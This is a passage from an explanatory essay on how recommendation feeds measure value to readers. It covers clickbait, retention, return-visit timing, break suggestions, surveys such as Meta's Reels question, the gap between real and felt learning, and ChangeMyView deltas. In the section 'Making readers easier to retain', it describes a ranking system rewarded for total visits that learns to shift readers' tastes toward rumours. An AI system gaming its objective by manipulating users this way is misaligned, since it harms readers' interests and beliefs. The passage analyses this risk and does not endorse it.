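The platform in Hébert and Zhong's model can send any signal, whereas most feeds choose among posts written by other people, who respond to what the feed rewards. Capozza, Haaland and colleagues (2026) say in their review of research on digital news, *News Consumption in the Digital Age*, that news outlets increasingly recruit readers from social media, which gives the outlets a stronger incentive to sensationalise.

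An invented example shows how creators might divide their effort between quality and clickbait. A post written without special effort is worth 2 points to a reader. Each unit of quality adds 1 point, and each unit of clickbait, such as a teasing headline or a needless cliffhanger, subtracts 1. Quality and clickbait add equally to engagement, but readers scroll past any post worth less than 0 to them. A unit of quality takes the creator 1 unit of effort, and competition for the top place in the feed pushes each creator to put in 13 units in total.

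| What the feed rewards | Cost of a unit of clickbait | Units of quality | Units of clickbait | Worth to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.25 | 10 | 12 | 0 |
| Engagement | 0.50 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Quality | 0.25 or 0.50 | 13 | 0 | 15 |
| Nothing, because the order is random | 0.25 or 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Clickbait gains engagement with less effort than quality does, but readers tolerate it only if the post is good enough to make up for it. Creators therefore improve quality partly so that they can use more clickbait, and the two rise together. When clickbait takes more effort to produce, quality falls from 10 to 8, because creators use less clickbait and need less quality to compensate for it.

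Readers would be better off with posts in random order than with a feed that rewards engagement, as long as plain posts have some value. Under random order, creators make no effort, but a plain post is still worth 2 to readers. Rewarding engagement leads creators to add clickbait until their posts are worth nothing to readers.

Researchers have tested one of these predictions on Twitter data and found that quality and the use of such tricks tend to rise together. This supports the reasoning, though a simpler explanation is that creators who work hard on their posts may also work hard on their headlines.

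Creators can also supply falsehoods, which Hébert and Zhong's model does not include. In *Ranking for engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio model a feedback loop between what users do and what the ranking makes visible. In their model, giving more weight to likes or reshares amplifies misinformation.

### Items that matter to a few people

A feed can also fail readers when good content exists and nobody is gaming the ranking. Suppose a service knows nothing about its 100 new users and can show them a football clip or a guide to eating well with kidney disease. All the numbers are again invented.

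| Item | Users who would click | Value to each of them | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football clip | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Kidney guide | 5 | 40 | 200 |

A feed that ranks by predicted clicks shows everyone the football clip, although the guide would do more than three times as much good. The feed counts every click the same, whether the item is worth 1 or 40 to the person who clicks.

The mistake can also reinforce itself. Three of the five people with kidney disease might click on the football clip because it is the best thing on offer. The service would record those clicks as interest in football and show them more of it. It would have no record of how they responded to the guide, because it never showed them the guide.

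Showing everyone both items once would largely solve this problem. Most users would still have the clip, so the service would lose few clicks, and the five people who needed the guide could be identified when they opened it. Similar guides could then rank highly for them even in a feed that ranked only by clicks, although their clicks wouldn't measure the guide's value to them, which was 40.

Corrections of false beliefs can have the same problem, since they teach only the people who hold the belief. If most users already know that antibiotics don't help a cold, an article saying so is very useful to Ana and the few others who don't. A feed that ranks by clicks shows it to whoever is most likely to open it, and that could easily be Ben, who already knows.

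## Return visits as a measure of value

The main argument for rewarding retention instead of clicks or time spent is that people decide more deliberately whether to return to an app than whether to keep scrolling. Someone scrolling at midnight may not be deciding anything, because the next post appears before they have thought about stopping. The next day they have more time to think, and if the evening felt wasted they can leave the app closed.

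### One more item

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan build a model around this difference. Each user has an impulsive side and a deliberate side, and the deliberate side's preferences count as what the user really wants. If an item appeals to the impulsive side, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the deliberate side decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to visit at all, knowing that impulse may make the visit too long. The model has four quantities:

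- v, the average value of an item while the deliberate side is still interested
- W, what the user could gain in the same time by doing something else
- q, the chance after each item that the deliberate side wants another (the content's "span")
- p, the chance that an item triggers the impulse to continue (its "moreishness", as with crisps)

The deliberate side wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. Impulse then keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and brings nothing. So:

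items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8 for Ana, so that she wants five items per visit.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Net benefit to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |

Once p passes about 0.91, the net benefit is negative and Ana stops visiting. If a service kept raising p, her visits would grow to 15 items and then stop altogether, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey". Better content could also have lengthened her visits. With no moreishness and a longer span, she might watch nine items and gain 18, compared with a gain of 6 from the same number of items in the third row.

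Longer visits can be worse for Ana even when she isn't acting on impulse. Suppose the service replaces a short instructional video with a long series on the same subject, so that v falls to 1.5 and q rises to 0.9. She now watches ten items and gains 5. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the content that produces the longest sessions isn't the best for the user, it either is more moreish than the best content or has a longer span and a lower value.

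Ana's decision to return shows only that she expects a net benefit above zero, which could be 1 or 10. We can learn more from a large group of readers because their alternatives differ. Suppose W is spread evenly between 0 and 3 across readers, and everything else matches the table above.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Share of readers who visit | Items per reader, including those who stay away | Average net benefit per reader |
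|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100% | 5 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 83% | 5 | 6.3 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 56% | 5 | 4.2 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 36% | 5 | 2.7 |

As readers become worse off, session length rises and total viewing doesn't change. Only the share of readers who visit tracks the benefit to readers, and the match is exact here because W is evenly spread and readers judge correctly what a visit is worth to them. Still, this is about the strongest case that can be made for retention.

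### Inferring value from the timing of visits

Impulse can also bring people back, for example when they pick up their phone without thinking. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to separate these visits from deliberate ones by their timing. They assume that the pull of a moreish visit fades quickly, while the pull of a useful one lasts. At any moment, the rate at which a reader returns is:

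rate = μ + Σ [a₁b₁e^(−b₁s) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂s)]

The sum runs over the reader's past visits, and s is the time since each one. The constant μ is the rate at which the reader would visit without the influence of past visits. Each past visit directly triggers a₁ extra visits on average through impulse and a₂ through usefulness, and b₁ and b₂ set how fast the two effects fade. Statisticians call this model a Hawkes process.

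The table compares two invented visits, using the fading speeds from the researchers' simulations (b₁ = 4 and b₂ = 1) and treating one unit of time as a day. The moreish visit has a₁ = 0.4 and a₂ = 0.1, and the useful visit has a₁ = 0.1 and a₂ = 0.4.

| | Moreish visit | Useful visit |
|---|---|---|
| Added return rate immediately afterwards | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| Added return rate after one day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
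| Added return rate after two days | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Extra visits within one day | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Extra visits in total | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both visits eventually lead to the same number of returns, so counting returns can't distinguish them. Next-day retention would rate the moreish visit higher. If the model is right, services that reward return visits need to look at returns after gaps longer than a day.

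To apply the model, Agarwal and colleagues describe each item by a list of numbers, which they assume the service already knows, and each visit by the average of its items' lists. Each reader has two unknown lists, one for what they find moreish and one for what they find useful. An algorithm searches for the values that make the recorded visiting times most probable, and the feed then ranks items by usefulness alone. The researchers prove that this method finds the true values given enough data, if the two effects fade at different speeds and readers see a wide enough variety of items. The proof also assumes that what readers see doesn't depend on when they visited before, so it doesn't cover a feed that updates itself after every visit.

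They tested the method only on simulated data. It recovered the two lists well when b₁ was 4 and b₂ was 1, but badly when the speeds were equal. Ranking by estimated usefulness achieved the highest possible utility, whereas ranking by a mixture of both lists lost almost half of it when the lists conflicted even slightly. But the simulated readers followed the model's rules, so the tests show only that the method works if the model is correct. One test used 1,024 samples of 1,000 visits each from a single simulated reader. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce that many visits. The researchers suggest pooling data from similar readers, which would help if those readers want the same things.

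The bigger problem is that the researchers assume the slow effect is usefulness, when the mathematics can only separate it from the fast one. Loyalty to a favourite commentator, or a habit that grows with each visit, could fade just as slowly. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model long-term addictive use, and that a service could raise its number of daily users with moreish content. They cite earlier evidence that utility and long-term retention are positively correlated, and expect their method to be, on average, a better guide than engagement. That is plausible, but nobody can confirm it from visiting times alone.

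### What readers would otherwise be doing

Whether staying is good for a reader also depends on the alternative. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, score every option on enrichment, which is what the person really wants from it, and temptation, which is its immediate appeal. In their model, people choose the option with the highest weighted average of the two, and they can always choose an option outside the platform.

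Suppose a student gives enrichment a weight of 0.25 and temptation a weight of 0.75, and the platform can recommend one of three videos. In the first case, the student's alternative to watching is revising for an exam, which has an enrichment of 10 and a choice score of 4. In the second, it is online gambling, which has an enrichment of −5 and a choice score of 4.75. The situations are based on the paper's examples, but the numbers are invented.

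| Recommended video | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Result if the alternative is revising | Result if the alternative is gambling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture | 6 | 2 | 3 | Leaves, gains 10 | Leaves, loses 5 |
| Popular science | 5 | 6 | 5.75 | Stays, gains 5 | Stays, gains 5 |
| Cats | 2 | 8 | 6.5 | Stays, gains 2 | Stays, gains 2 |

If a platform can recommend a dull lecture, a popular science video or a cat video, the lecture is best for a student with an exam, because it sends them back to their books. The science video is best for a student tempted to gamble. The cat video is the most likely to keep either student on the platform, but it is not the best choice for either of them.

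Anwar and colleagues prove that the platform does best by always choosing the item that leads to the most expected enrichment, including any enrichment from leaving. In simulations with 1,000 users, this rule beat ranking by clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone. It also did best in a test using real film ratings from the MovieLens website, although the researchers had to simulate the clicks. Besides data on behaviour, the rule needs readers' ratings and an estimate of how enriching their alternatives are, perhaps from a short survey. It assumes that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate an item than when they choose one.

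Readers can also avoid content on purpose to steer the feed towards what they want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user as having a deliberate side that decides whether to engage with an item and an impulsive side that decides for how long. The algorithm aims to maximise engagement and has a model of how users behave in general, but it must infer each user's type.

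One of the paper's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but also loves a distracting singer. Suppose the singer holds their attention for 10 minutes and calm music for 4. If they always accept both, the algorithm gets more engagement by recommending the singer. Calm music yields more only if they accept the singer less than 40% of the time, since 40% of 10 minutes is 4. Each time they refuse the singer, they give up some enjoyment now in return for better recommendations later.

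Shirali shows that this is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead, and that the others end up serving the algorithm's goal. A signal that takes a little extra effort, such as an additional click to show disinterest, can greatly reduce how far ahead users need to look. The model covers choices within a session, but the same reasoning could apply to whole visits. Someone might stay away from a service they value because returning would lead it to show them more of what they don't want.

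### When breaks increase visits

Looking further ahead can also change what a service finds profitable. A service rewarded for minutes watched today has no reason to suggest that anyone take a break, but one rewarded for visits over a year might. Saig and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, model this with equations that ecologists use for predators and prey. Good recommendations make people visit more often, frequent use wears out their interest, and a loss of interest reduces their visits. Suggesting breaks gives their interest time to recover. In the long run, the visiting rate settles at:

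visits = c × x × (1 − kx), where x = 1/(1 − b)

Here b is the share of visits on which the service suggests a break instead of showing an item. c is how fast interest recovers relative to how fast use wears it out, and k is how fast the habit of visiting fades relative to how strongly recommendations build it. If c is 10 visits a week and k is 0.25, a user who gets no break suggestions visits 7.5 times a week. The share of breaks that maximizes visits is 1 − 2k, which in this example is half of all visits and raises the rate to 10 a week. When k is 0.5 or more, suggesting breaks doesn't increase visits.

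The equations also imply that a user can check the app more often but see less in it. If the service shows an item on only half of 10 weekly visits, the user sees 5 items a week, compared with 7.5 before. This could be healthy, or it could mean more interruptions to their day.

In simulations based on MovieLens ratings, personalised breaks raised long-run engagement by 5.98%. A simpler rule of suggesting a break whenever use passed a fixed threshold raised it by 5.74%, with the threshold chosen in hindsight. Saig and Rosenfeld say that further work is needed to establish how well the model fits reality. They also assume that long-term engagement is closely linked to well-being, and do not test this.

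### Deliberate returns without learning

Even if a service could identify every deliberate return, it couldn't tell from them which readers had learned something. In these models, value means what people want on reflection, so Ben could return deliberately for entertainment, and the reader who believed post B could do so for more posts like it.

A reader's decision to return also depends on what she expects from the next visit, so it needn't reflect the value of the last one. Suppose a full answer to Ana's question is worth 10 to her, and the effort of each visit subtracts 1. If the service answers in one visit, she gains 9 and has no reason to come back. If it publishes the answer in five daily parts, she gains only 5, but retention is higher because she returns four times for the rest of the answer. Each return is sensible, since the remaining parts are worth more to her than the effort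 of the visits they require.

If Ana gets her answer at once, the fair test would be whether she returns when she next has a question, but the service has no data on when she has one.

### Making readers easier to retain

In the models above, readers' tastes are fixed. Interest can run out in Saig and Rosenfeld's model, but what a person finds interesting doesn't change. If recommendations can change people's tastes, a service can also raise retention by shifting its readers toward tastes that make them easier to bring back.

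In an invented example, a reader opens an app every day until she skips a day, and then she never returns. If the feed shows her careful explanations, the chance that she returns the next day is 80% after every visit. If it shows her rumours, the chance is 70% after each of the first three visits, because she doesn't much like them. From the fourth visit on, she has acquired a taste for them, and the chance is 95%.

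| Number of days the service plans for | Expected visits with explanations | Expected visits with rumours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.70 |
| 7 | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| 12 | 4.66 | 4.73 |
| No limit | 5.00 | 9.05 |

A system does better with explanations if it plans for 11 days or fewer, and with rumours if it plans for 12 or more. It doesn't need any concept of manipulation to find this strategy. If engineers reward it for total visits and let it try different sequences of posts, it can learn that losing a few readers in the first week leads to more visits overall. Its log would show the daily return rate of the remaining readers rising from 70% to 95%, but better posts could equally cause that rise.

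This undermines one of retention's main advantages. A long horizon stops a service from exhausting its readers for a quick gain, but it also gives the service time to benefit from changing their tastes. Shortening the horizon would weaken that incentive but bring back the incentive to use clickbait.

*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) models a user's tastes as a list of numbers that recommendations can alter. The reward from each recommendation depends on the user's current tastes, so a recommendation today can affect later rewards. Each user arrives with a fixed probability, so the model covers changes in how people respond to items but not whether they come back. Neither the model nor the invented example shows how much real feeds change people's tastes.

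*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a more direct remedy, which is to penalize a system for changing what its users want. It is hard to decide which changes are bad. A good introduction to chemistry also changes what people want to read, and a penalty on every change would discourage it. Asking the reader may not settle the matter, because she would have objected to a diet of rumours before the change but enjoys it afterwards. Retention depends only on what she wants afterwards. There is sometimes a better test for changes in her beliefs, because a rumour about antibiotics can be shown to be false whether or not she has come to like reading it.

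### What a return visit does measure

A return visit shows that a reader found a service worth opening again, given their habits, their current tastes and the alternatives. If sessions get longer while fewer people come back, the service is probably relying on impulse, and total viewing time might never show this. Returns after a week or a month are probably better evidence of value than returns the next day, because a passing impulse has had time to fade.

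Retention is harder to interpret when it falls on a service that people use to look things up, or when it rises after a service has influenced its readers' tastes for months.

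## Asking readers what they valued

A service can ask readers whether they valued something instead of inferring it from return visits. In 2019 Facebook introduced the survey question "Is this post worth your time?", and its *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (2021) says that the company aims to show people more posts like those they call worthwhile near the top of their feeds. A reader who gets an answer and closes the app can now report that the visit went well, which the log would not have shown. But Ana and Ben would probably both say, correctly, that the article on antibiotics was worth their time.

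### From an answer to a ranking

Likes and clicks come disproportionately from a small group of very active users. A survey can avoid this by choosing at random which people to ask, and about which posts, but getting them to answer is difficult. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025) describes a research news service whose unpaid volunteers rarely responded to weekly surveys, even though the researchers had cut each topic to a single question.

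People who answer may also differ from those who don't. Suppose a service asks 1,000 frequent users and 1,000 occasional users a question. Of the frequent users, 100 answer and 80 say yes. Of the occasional users, 20 answer and 8 say yes. The raw share of yes answers is 88 out of 120, or 73%. To correct for the difference in response rates, the service divides each answer by its group's response rate, so a frequent user's answer counts 10 times and an occasional user's counts 50 times. The corrected share is 60%.

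To correct for differences in who answers surveys, large services use information such as age, country and past activity to estimate how likely each person is to respond. The correction works only if people who answer have similar opinions to people with the same traits who don't. If occasional users are more likely to answer when they enjoyed a post, the corrected share of people who enjoyed it will still be too high.

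The next step is to train a model on the answers and use it to predict what everyone else would have said. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a one-day workshop with 18 participants, whose evidence came mostly from inside large platforms. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If half of all answers were yes and the model predicted yes half the time, a correlation of 0.2 would mean it was right 60% of the time.

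Finally, the service adds the prediction to the ranking score. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance* (2026), who work at Meta, give the formula for a video feed on a large platform. With p as the predicted probability of a favourable answer, it is:

final score = base score + α, if p is above 0.76

final score = base score − β × (0.38 − p), if p is below 0.38

Items between the two thresholds keep their base score. Engineers choose α and β and set the upper threshold so that about 80% of the items above it would get a favourable answer.

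The antibiotics article (post A) had a base score of 0.319 in Ana's feed, and the post about a hidden cure (post B) had 0.295. If α is 0.05 and the predicted probability of a favourable answer is 0.60 for A and 0.80 for B, post B rises to 0.345 and takes first place. A survey term helps accurate posts only if readers tend to answer more favourably about them.

The service has to predict most readers' answers from their past behaviour and the post itself, so two readers with the same records get the same prediction for a post, even if their answers would have differed.

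### Meta's survey for Reels

Meta uses this method for Reels, Facebook's feed of short videos. It asks randomly chosen viewers to answer "To what extent does this video match your interests?" on a scale from 1 to 5. Engineers weight the answers, convert each one to a yes or a no, and train a small model on them. The model's inputs include predictions from the main ranking system. Meta then gives a modest boost to videos with a high predicted match and moves down those with a low one.

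Meta's 2026 post compares this model with the rules of thumb it replaced. Precision is the share of videos a method labelled as matches that viewers also called matches. Recall is the share of viewers' matches that the method found, and accuracy is the share of all videos it labelled correctly.

| | Earlier rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | 45.4% | 66.1% |
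| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |

Social Media Today reported that Meta's alignment with true interests had risen from 48.3% to more than 70%. This seems to compare the old precision with the new accuracy, whereas precision rose to 63.2%.

Viewers reported a match in about 39% of answers, a share that can be calculated from the three measures in either column. For every 1,000 answers, the new model would label about 411 videos as matches. About 260 of those labels would be correct, and the model would miss another 133 matches. Always guessing "no match" would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the earlier rules. The new model is clearly better than that, but it still gets more than a quarter of videos wrong.

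In a randomised test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Viewers seem to have got more of what interests them, but a match with someone's interests is a poor guide to learning, and a closer match may even go with less learning. Ben, who likes reading about medicine, might give the antibiotics article a 5 without learning anything from it. Ana, who has no interest in medicine, might give it a 2 even though she learned from it.

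### The choice of question

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they already used predictions of how users would answer survey questions about individual items. But the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* calls surveys "far from pervasive" as ranking signals, because answers are noisy and people get annoyed when they are asked often. Both could be true if surveys are common on the largest platforms, which can collect enough answers, and rare elsewhere.

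Wording strongly affects survey answers. Participants told Cunningham and colleagues that people often answer "Does this post make you angry?" differently from "Do you think this post would make people angry?" They also said that it is hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. "Worth your time" is an easy standard to meet, so it does little to separate good posts from excellent ones. YouTube tried to solve this with a five-point scale that had four favourable options, from "good" to "absolutely outstanding".

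Several platforms tried different wordings until they found a question whose answers agreed with their existing measures of quality. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "Is this post good for the world?" because the answers correlated with measures of misinformation. This can be a sensible way to find a useful signal, but it means the company decided what counted as good before it asked anyone, and the survey makes that decision look like the users' own.

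In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook began using predictions of whether people would say a post was "worth your time" in its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Facebook also used signals such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post to predict which posts people would dislike. Ranking with these predictions led to a 3.9% rise in a survey measure of whether posts help people understand political issues. These results are among the best signs that asking people what they value, or letting them object to posts, can lead to a better-informed audience. But they are based on what people saw and what they said in surveys, and don't show whether anyone learned anything.

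Surveys can also cover bad experiences. *USM* (2024) describes a platform that added a survey model to its ranking, after which reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%.

Survey questions about a person's life or overall attitudes rarely detect an effect from ranking changes. Cunningham and colleagues say that these changes usually move measures like well-being and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations, where a standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person is from the average. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05, an experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group, and for an effect of 0.01 it needs about 157,000. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 after large changes to its ranking and found no difference in general well-being. This doesn't show that feeds have no effect on well-being, partly because publishers change what they produce in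 response to ranking, and an experiment on individual readers doesn't measure that.

### What makes an answer valid

A measure is valid if it captures what its users want to measure. Milli and colleagues' 2021 model estimated whether people valued a tweet. They used five kinds of evidence for validity described in the standard handbook on educational and psychological testing. The table applies these to an invented survey question, "Did you learn something from this post?"

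| Evidence based on | What it would mean for this question |
|---|---|
| Content | The answer should cover everything that matters about learning. A yes leaves out whether the reader learned something true |
| Thought processes | People should say yes because they learned something, and not because the post was well written |
| Internal structure | Readers who say they learned a fact should also say they hadn't known it before |
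| Other variables | Readers who say yes should improve more on a test than readers who say no |
| Consequences | Readers of a feed that ranks by yes answers should end up better informed |

Behavioural data needs the same checks. On Twitter, for example, people sometimes pressed the favourite button to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation, so Milli and colleagues did not treat a favourite as proof that the person valued the tweet.

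The researchers tested their own model mainly by checking its internal structure. They assumed a 50% chance that a user valued a tweet, and expected a click to raise it. In the simplest version of the model, the chance after a click was zero, and in a second version it was 31.6%. They noticed that people often click on a notification to see what it is before asking to see less of that kind. Once the model allowed for this, the chance after a click was 65.2%. This is a reasonable way to find mistakes, but the researchers had to know roughly what the right answer was. For learning, the most useful check is the test of knowledge in the fourth row of the table, because it doesn't depend on what readers think of a post.

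### What Twitter users said they wanted

Survey answers can at least show whether a feed gives people what they would choose on reflection. To find out, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, which *PNAS Nexus* published in 2025.

A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each participant. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants saw both sets in random order. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it, how it made them feel and, if it was political, what they thought of each political side after reading it.

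Participants rated the engagement-ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than the chronological ones, and they rated the political tweets 0.18 lower than those in the chronological set. The engagement-ranked tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24), and participants felt worse about their political opponents after reading them. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the same ranking kept people on the site for longer, even though it selected political tweets that participants said they wanted less.

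The researchers then built each person a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want more like it, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked one.

Most of that improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, but hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People had asked for less politics that annoyed them, not for less hostile or more accurate politics. Someone who is wrong about a policy might learn most from an opponent's tweet and still say no when asked if they want more like it.

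This part of the study was exploratory, and each third feed drew on only about twenty tweets, half of them selected by engagement ranking. A platform could choose from thousands, including polite tweets from the other side that people might welcome. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed showed much less hostility towards opponents, and readers didn't see more from their own side. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The study measured feelings and preferences but didn't test whether any of the three feeds left people better informed.

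### A survey chosen because it predicts returns

A company can choose between questions by testing which one best predicts something it cares about. Bakhshi and colleagues compared three questions about recommended videos, using between 58,000 and 77,000 answers to each from 18 countries. They trained a model to predict from people's behaviour and background whether they would come back and watch videos the next day, then added the answers to one question at a time.

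| Answers added to the model | Correct predictions of next-day return |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| "Was this video worth your time?" | 78.0% |
| "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | 78.2% |
| How likely the viewer is to come back to the platform for similar posts | 83.0% |

Only the last question made a statistically significant difference. That isn't very surprising, since it asks people to predict the same behaviour that the model predicts. The question still has an advantage over counting return visits, because each answer refers to one video.

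A survey question can fail this test even when it records a reader's satisfaction correctly. Suppose Ana finds a video that shows her how to fix a dripping tap. She would say it was completely worth her time and that she is very unlikely to return for similar videos. If she stays away the next day, only her second answer has predicted her behavior. A company that picks its survey this way will drop the question that recorded her satisfaction and keep the one that counts against the video. The reader who believed post B and wants more from its author would answer "very likely" to that second question, and so would Ben.

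If a survey question predicted returns perfectly, the company would learn nothing about a reader from the answer that it couldn't learn from the next day's log. To be useful as evidence of learning, survey answers have to differ from retention in cases like Ana's tap. The "worth your time" question could therefore be a good measure of value even though it failed to predict returns. But that failure isn't evidence that it is one, since random answers would also fail to predict them.

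When the platform used predicted answers to the return question in its ranking for 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.030% (±0.026), and reports of bad content fell by about 1.4%. The fall in reports suggests that people are less willing to return to content they find offensive or low in quality. Bakhshi and colleagues caution that their results cover only next-day returns and a two-week test, and don't establish any longer-term value to users.

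### Whether readers can tell that they learned

None of the deployed questions asks people if they learned anything. A service could easily add one, but people might not know the answer.

In *Measuring Actual Learning versus Feeling of Learning in Response to Being Actively Engaged in the Classroom*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) tested this with 149 physics students at Harvard. They randomly split the students into two groups. In one class, the first group listened to a polished lecture while the second solved problems together before the instructor explained the solutions. The groups swapped methods for the next topic. Both groups had the same material and handouts, and after each class they took a multiple-choice test and said how much they felt they had learned.

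Students who had solved problems scored about half a standard deviation higher on the test than students who had listened to the lecture, but felt they had learned less, by a similar amount. The researchers attribute this to the ease of following a smooth lecture, which students take as a sign that they have understood. Working through a problem is slow and shows students what they don't know, so it can feel like failure even while they are learning.

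In this experiment, ranking by answers to "Did you learn something?" would have favored the method that taught students less. A feed that ranked by that question could make the same mistake, as could a university that ranked its lecturers by it. The result might not carry over exactly to feeds, where people read for a minute or two and have no instructor. People probably misjudge their learning less when they look up a single fact than when they study physics, since most people can tell whether they knew an exchange rate before they saw it.

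A related problem is that people can overestimate what they learn from news feeds. In *A Little Bit of Knowledge* (2019), Anspach, Jennings and Arceneaux randomly assigned people to read a full news article, short previews of articles in a Facebook feed, or nothing on the topic. They then asked factual questions and had people estimate how well they had done. People who had read only the previews tended to overestimate their knowledge, especially those drawn to strong emotions. Schäfer's *Illusion of Knowledge through Facebook News?* (2020) also found that brief news posts can make people feel informed without teaching them much. People who felt better informed held their opinions more strongly and were more willing to discuss them.

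In both cases people had read something about the topic, so they had some reason to feel informed, but they misjudged how much they had learned. Previews take far less time to read than articles, so if both leave readers feeling equally well informed, a ranking system that maximises how much readers feel they learn per minute will fill the feed with previews.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021) that the feeling of understanding can also stop people from learning more. Nobody has time to investigate everything, so people must decide when they have thought about a question for long enough. Nguyen suggests that they often stop when things feel clear. This usually works, because real understanding does make it easier to explain things and see how they are connected. But someone can deliberately create the same feeling to stop others from asking questions.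 Nguyen compares this to food companies exploiting people's taste for sugar, which was once a fairly good guide to nutrition. His main examples are conspiracy theories, which offer an explanation for everything, and bureaucratic scores, which make complicated matters look simple.

Post B would work this way. If doctors are hiding a cure for colds, that explains why Ana's doctor refused her antibiotics, and why she found the same advice from the pharmacist and in textbooks. Every source that could correct her would then look like more evidence for the theory. She might sincerely report that she had never understood the subject so well, and stop looking. The true article would be less satisfying because it offers no cure for her cold.

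We can't tell from Nguyen's argument how often this happens, and a feeling of clarity is still more likely to accompany a good explanation than a confusing one. But the argument gives us reason to expect that link to weaken once a system rewards the feeling, because giving readers a feeling of clarity takes writers less effort than helping them understand. The same effect could influence people who rate a chatbot's answer with a thumbs-up.

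### "Did this change your view?"

Asking readers whether their view changed might work better. Ana could answer yes and Ben no, a difference that clicks, return visits and ratings of worth could not show.

ChangeMyView, a discussion forum on Reddit, has used a version of this question since 2013. Someone posts an opinion with their reasons for it, and other people try to change their mind. If a comment succeeds, the poster replies with a delta (Δ), the mathematical symbol for change, and has to explain what changed. A bot checks the reply and adds the delta to the commenter's public count. Partial changes of view count, and people other than the original poster can also give deltas.

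A delta is more informative than a yes in a survey because the poster has to explain what changed. This makes it harder to give one out of politeness, and other people can see whether the explanation makes sense. The delta also identifies the comment that the poster believes was responsible, though a poster who had read thirty comments might credit the last one for a change that the others caused.

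In *Winning Arguments* (2016), Tan, Niculae and colleagues studied persuasion by comparing comments that earned a delta with similar comments in the same discussion that didn't. The successful comments tended to be longer and to use different words from the original post, perhaps because they raised points the poster hadn't considered. The comparison is evidence of what persuades people, but it doesn't test whether the comments were true.

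The table shows what a delta would record for four invented people who discuss the false claim that antibiotics shorten a cold. Each percentage is the probability that the person gives to the claim.

| Before | After | Delta | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | Yes | Much better |
| 80% | 70% | Yes | Slightly better |
| 10% | 70% | Yes | Much worse |
| 5% | 5%, but now knows why | No | Unchanged, though the belief has better support |

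The first three people each give one delta, although one of them changed far more than another and the third was right to begin with. Only their written explanations could show these differences. The fourth person learned how antibiotics work but gives no delta, because their view stayed the same. Deltas also don't measure whether a change lasts, and some posters will have returned to their old opinion a week later.

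The people who give deltas are unusual, too. They chose to post an opinion for strangers to argue against, and the forum requires them to be open to changing it. Many more people read the discussion without commenting, and some may change their minds in either direction without telling anyone. A feed's operator could put the question to a random sample of readers instead, but they would have less practice at admitting they were wrong, and many wouldn't want to write an explanation.

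## Scoring changes in belief

A delta records that someone changed their mind, but not whether their new view is more accurate. To check, a service could ask readers how likely a claim is to be true before and after they read about it, then compare both answers with what turns out to be true.

### Three readers of one forecast

Suppose Cara, Dan and Eve each give a 40% chance to the claim that the central bank will cut interest rates next month. They read some posts about it and answer again. The claim turns out to be true. The Brier score of each answer is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

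| Reader | Before | After | Score before | Score after | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cara | 40% | 60% | 0.36 | 0.16 | −0.20 (better) |
| Dan | 40% | 20% | 0.36 | 0.64 | +0.28 (worse) |
| Eve | 40% | 40% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 |

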